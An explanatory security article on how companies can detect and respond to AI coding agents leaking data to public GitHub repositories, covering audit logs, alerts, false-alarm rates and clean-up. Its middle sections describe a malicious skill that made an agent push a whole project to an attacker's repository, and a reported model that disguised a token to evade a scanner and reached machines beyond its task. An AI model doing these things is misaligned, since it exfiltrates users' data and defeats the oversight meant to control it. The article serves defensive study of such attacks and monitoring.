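Unless a company uses managed accounts, its GitHub audit log covers only the enterprise account and the organisations within it, according to GitHub's *Audited actions*. Events in a developer's personal account go to the developer's own security log. The audit log would therefore have missed most of the PixelLeak uploads, which went to personal accounts. With managed accounts, the company can audit everything its users do on GitHub.com, according to Microsoft's *GitHub Enterprise Managed Users*.

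A company without managed accounts can keep a list of its employees' GitHub usernames and check their public activity. GitHub publishes a feed of public events, and an outside archive has stored them for the past decade, according to Leon's *Anyone can Access Deleted and Private Repository Data on GitHub*. Some leaks are also recognisable. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos* reports that the screenshot tool gitshot, for example, puts its images under a distinctive tag. A company can search its employees' repositories for that tag, but any data it finds will already be public.

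GitHub also keeps Git events, including pushes, for only seven days, compared with about six months for other audit events, according to its *Access, capture, and consume your audit logs*. At one company in the PixelLeak investigation, agents began publishing screenshots about two months before Glow started contacting organisations. Even if the audit log had covered those repositories, its records of the first pushes would have been gone by then.

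Companies can keep audit log events for longer by sending them to their own log system. GitHub's *Streaming the audit log for your enterprise* explains that the stream includes only activity after the company turns it on. If the company pauses the stream, GitHub holds up to seven days of events, but after a pause of three weeks it discards them all. The stream includes API requests only if the company enables a separate setting, and then only requests to endpoints that GitHub considers relevant to security.

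Comments can be harder to monitor than pushes. The May 2024 version of GitHub's event list has entries for editing and deleting a comment on a commit, but none for posting one. To detect leaks like those in Comment and Control, a company could use a repository webhook to send each new comment to a scanner, but only in repositories it controls.

An unusual location is also a poor warning sign for agents, because GitHub's audit log may not show an IP address. GitHub (2022) said that the log would not show IP addresses for activity on public repositories. *Now You See Me*, a guide to GitHub's logs by the security company Mitiga, says that events from apps, deploy keys and personal access tokens, which are the credentials agents use, may also have no IP address.

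### Six useful alerts

| Alert | Where to look | Common harmless cause |
|---|---|---|
| New remote (a saved address for another repository) | Agent session or the clone's git settings | The agent is working on a fork |
| Push outside the company's organisations | Proxy log | A contribution to an open-source project |
| New public repository | Audit log for the company's organisations, public activity for personal accounts | A planned open-source release |
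| Change from private to public | Audit log | A planned open-source release |
| New or altered webhook | Audit log | A new deployment tool |
| Edited build job | Messages from a repository webhook, which list the changed files | Routine maintenance |

An alert for a new git remote can come before any data leaves, because adding a remote changes only the agent's local clone. The alert won't catch every push to an unfamiliar repository, since git can also push directly to a URL that hasn't been saved as a remote.

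New public repositories and visibility changes are rare enough at most companies for a person to check each one immediately. When an owner makes a private repository public, everyone can see not only its files but also the commits made up to that point in its private forks, which are linked copies of the repository under other accounts or organisations, according to GitHub's *What happens to forks when a repository is deleted or changes visibility*.

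The webhook alert should cover changes to existing webhooks as well as new ones, because an attacker could redirect an existing webhook to a different address. GitHub records such a change as `hook.config_changed`. An alert on workflow files misses altered tests, so it can't replace a review before a build job starts.

### Mitiga's test with an empty log

In early 2026, Mitiga tested whether a skill (a saved set of instructions) could make an agent send out a developer's whole project without the developer noticing. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains that once a user approves a skill, it can keep permission to read files, download code and open network connections without asking again.

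Mitiga's *007* describes a skill that appeared to help write software tests. The researchers loaded it into Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. On the first run, Cursor didn't fully follow the skill's instructions, so they had Cursor rewrite the skill to need fewer approvals. The agent then wrote tests that looked excellent, pushed the whole project to the attacker's public GitHub repository and opened a pull request there. The user had to respond only four times.

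The data left through an ordinary git push. Mitiga's claim that the attack left the audit trail empty refers to `skill-audit.log`, a local Cursor log, not GitHub's audit log. Mitiga doesn't explain what Cursor normally writes to that file, so an empty file doesn't mean the push left no trace. A decrypting proxy would have revealed the attacker's repository in the path, and the agent's session might have shown the new remote. The company's GitHub audit log probably wouldn't have shown the push, because it went to somebody else's repository.

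Mitiga made this skill for the test. It also described how a criminal could promote such a skill with fake downloads and votes, but it did not try this. Malicious skills have reached real users, however. Li and colleagues cite a July 2026 campaign that collected SSH keys and cloud credentials and passed 1.7 million installations before it was disrupted.

Mitiga recommends reviewing every skill before installation and treating instructions that suppress output or pre-approve commands as warning signs. This review can happen before the agent has access to any private code, whereas most of the alerts above trigger only after a write has started.

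### False alarms in a hypothetical company

Leaks are probably a tiny share of all pushes, so even an accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a company's agents make 20,000 pushes a day, 2 of which are leaks, and a detector flags 90% of leaks and 0.5% of harmless pushes. Each day it would flag about 100 harmless pushes and, on average, 1.8 leaks.

On an average day, the detector flags 2 × 0.9 = 1.8 leaks and 19,998 × 0.005 ≈ 100 harmless pushes. The share of alerts that are real is

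pc / (pc + (1 − p)f)

where p is the share of pushes that are leaks, c is the share of leaks that the detector catches, and f is its false-alarm rate. Here the result is about 1.8%, or one real leak in every 57 alerts. If each alert takes ten minutes to check, the company needs about 17 hours of work a day, and reviewers who see dozens of false alarms in a row may well dismiss the real one.

A better catch rate would barely help, because 98% of the detector's alerts would still be false even if it caught every leak. Half of the alerts would be real only if the false-alarm rate fell from one in 200 harmless pushes to about one in 11,000.

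Filtering pushes by destination reduces the load much more easily. Suppose 19,900 of the pushes go to private repositories on an approved list, and the company runs the detector only on the other 100.

| Method | Pushes checked | Leaks flagged per day | False alarms per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| No destination rule | 20,000 | 1.8 | 100 |
| Destination rule, with both leaks going to unlisted repositories | 100 | 1.8 | 0.5 |
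| Destination rule, with one leak going to a listed repository | 100 | 0.9 | 0.5 |

The last row shows a leak that the rule misses. If an agent leaks data through a build job in an approved repository, the detector never examines that push, so the company would need a separate check for such leaks.

The detector may also raise more false alarms on unfamiliar destinations than on routine pushes, but even at ten times the assumed rate, it would raise only about five a day. The company could also hold all 100 unlisted pushes for a person to check. This would take about as long as reviewing the original alerts, but if both leaks went to unlisted repositories, the reviewer would see them before the data left.

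### OpenAI's monitoring of whole sessions

A detector that checks one push at a time can miss what the agent did beforehand. After the 2026 incidents with its long-running model, OpenAI introduced a monitor that reads the whole session as it develops, looking for signs that the model is getting around a user's instruction or a safety limit. If the monitor finds any, it can pause the session and alert the user, who inspects the work and decides whether the model should continue.

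In OpenAI's example, a model disguised an authentication token after a scanner blocked it. The model was trying to get other systems' private solutions to a problem from the evaluation server. Each step could look acceptable in isolation, but the model had written in its comments and reasoning that it was avoiding the scanner. A monitor with access to the whole session could connect those statements to the commands.

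To test the new safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small set of internal tasks in which the model had previously misbehaved. It reports that the safeguards caught "considerably more" of the unwanted actions and that every action they missed was low severity. OpenAI doesn't give the number of tasks, the catch rate or the false-alarm rate, so another company can't use the result to estimate how many leaks the monitor would stop or how often it would interrupt normal work. OpenAI says the first version was deliberately cautious and that it has since worked to reduce unnecessary interruptions.

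The replay also favours the safeguards, because OpenAI built them after studying these failures. The model didn't necessarily repeat the same actions, since its behaviour varies and OpenAI could not recreate every environment exactly. The severity ratings are OpenAI's own. In one miss, the model connected to other machines belonging to its user and tried but failed to reach other employees' machines. That might have been more serious if those machines had held customer data.

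OpenAI had seen no serious circumvention in the several weeks after it restored access. This is encouraging, but access was limited, and OpenAI doesn't say how many sessions the period covered.

OpenAI doesn't say whether the monitor checks an action before or after it runs. This matters for leaks because pausing the agent after a push cannot recall the data. The monitor checks whether the agent has broken its limits, but the PixelLeak agents apparently had no instruction against using public repositories. A company would have to give the agent a clear rule about where it may publish before such a monitor could reliably recognise a breach.

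### The order of a response

When somebody finds a leak, the priority is to stop further damage. Cleaning up the published files takes longer and may not fully succeed.

1. **Stop the session.** The operator should stop the whole sandbox, because a malicious program may keep running after the model stops. Before deleting the sandbox, the operator should save its logs and export the code host's Git events. Other agents that use the same skill or package need to stop as well.
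2. **Revoke the tokens.** This includes the agent's own token and every credential in the leaked data. The operator should also remove any webhook that the agent created.
3. **Remove the data.** If the agent created a repository just for the upload, the owner can delete it. The owner should first save a copy as evidence and list any forks, which may be harder to find afterwards. Data in a repository that the company still needs requires a more careful clean-up.
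4. **Search for copies.** These may be in forks, pull requests, cached pages and other people's clones.
5. **Treat the data as copied.** The contestants who used OpenAI's pull request had read it before OpenAI closed it. A company that has leaked customer records should therefore tell the customers, even if it finds no evidence of a download.

GitHub's *Removing sensitive data from a repository* also recommends revoking leaked credentials before trying to remove them. If the leak contained only a password or key, revoking it may be enough, and rewriting the repository's history may not be worth the effort.

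### What survives deletion on GitHub

Git keeps old versions of deleted files, so the owner has to rewrite every commit from the leak onwards and replace the history on GitHub. This changes the commits' identifiers, and the owner may have to turn off branch protection temporarily. A colleague, or an agent in a saved sandbox, can accidentally push the data back from a clone made before the clean-up.

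After the rewrite, the old commits may still be available in clones and forks, in pull requests that refer to them, and on cached pages that anyone can open with the commit's identifier. The company can ask GitHub Support to remove the cached pages and the references in pull requests. According to GitHub's *从存储库中删除敏感数据*, the Chinese edition of the guide for GitHub.com, Support helps only if it decides that replacing credentials would not be enough. It completes the removal only once no fork refers to the data. GitHub doesn't give out fork owners' contact details, so the company has to find and persuade them itself. On GitHub Enterprise Server, the company's site administrator does this work, but any remaining reference in a branch, tag, pull request or fork still prevents full removal.

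Deleting the whole repository may not remove its commits either. GitHub stores a repository and its forks as one network, and Leon showed that commits from a deleted repository remained available through any surviving fork, even if the fork's owner had never downloaded them. In one case, a major technology company deleted a repository that contained an employee's private key, but Leon could still read the key through a fork. Leon also found 40 working API keys in deleted forks of three popular repositories belonging to a large AI company.

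According to GitHub's documentation, Support can erase commits from storage if its conditions are met, so Leon's claim that such data is available forever seems too strong. But an owner doesn't start that process by pressing delete. GitHub told Leon that it had designed repositories to work this way, and Leon concluded that replacing a leaked key is the only secure remedy.

Changing the repository back to private is similarly limited, because any fork made while it was public stays public. GitHub confirms that such a fork survives even if the owner then deletes the original.

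When the data is in a stranger's repository, the company can't delete it. GitHub's policy on private information suggests contacting the repository's owner before sending GitHub a removal request, for example by opening an issue or pull request. That may work for an accidental copy, but a public issue about leaked records would show others where to find them. If the owner is the attacker, asking first would give them time to make more copies, so the company should go directly to GitHub.
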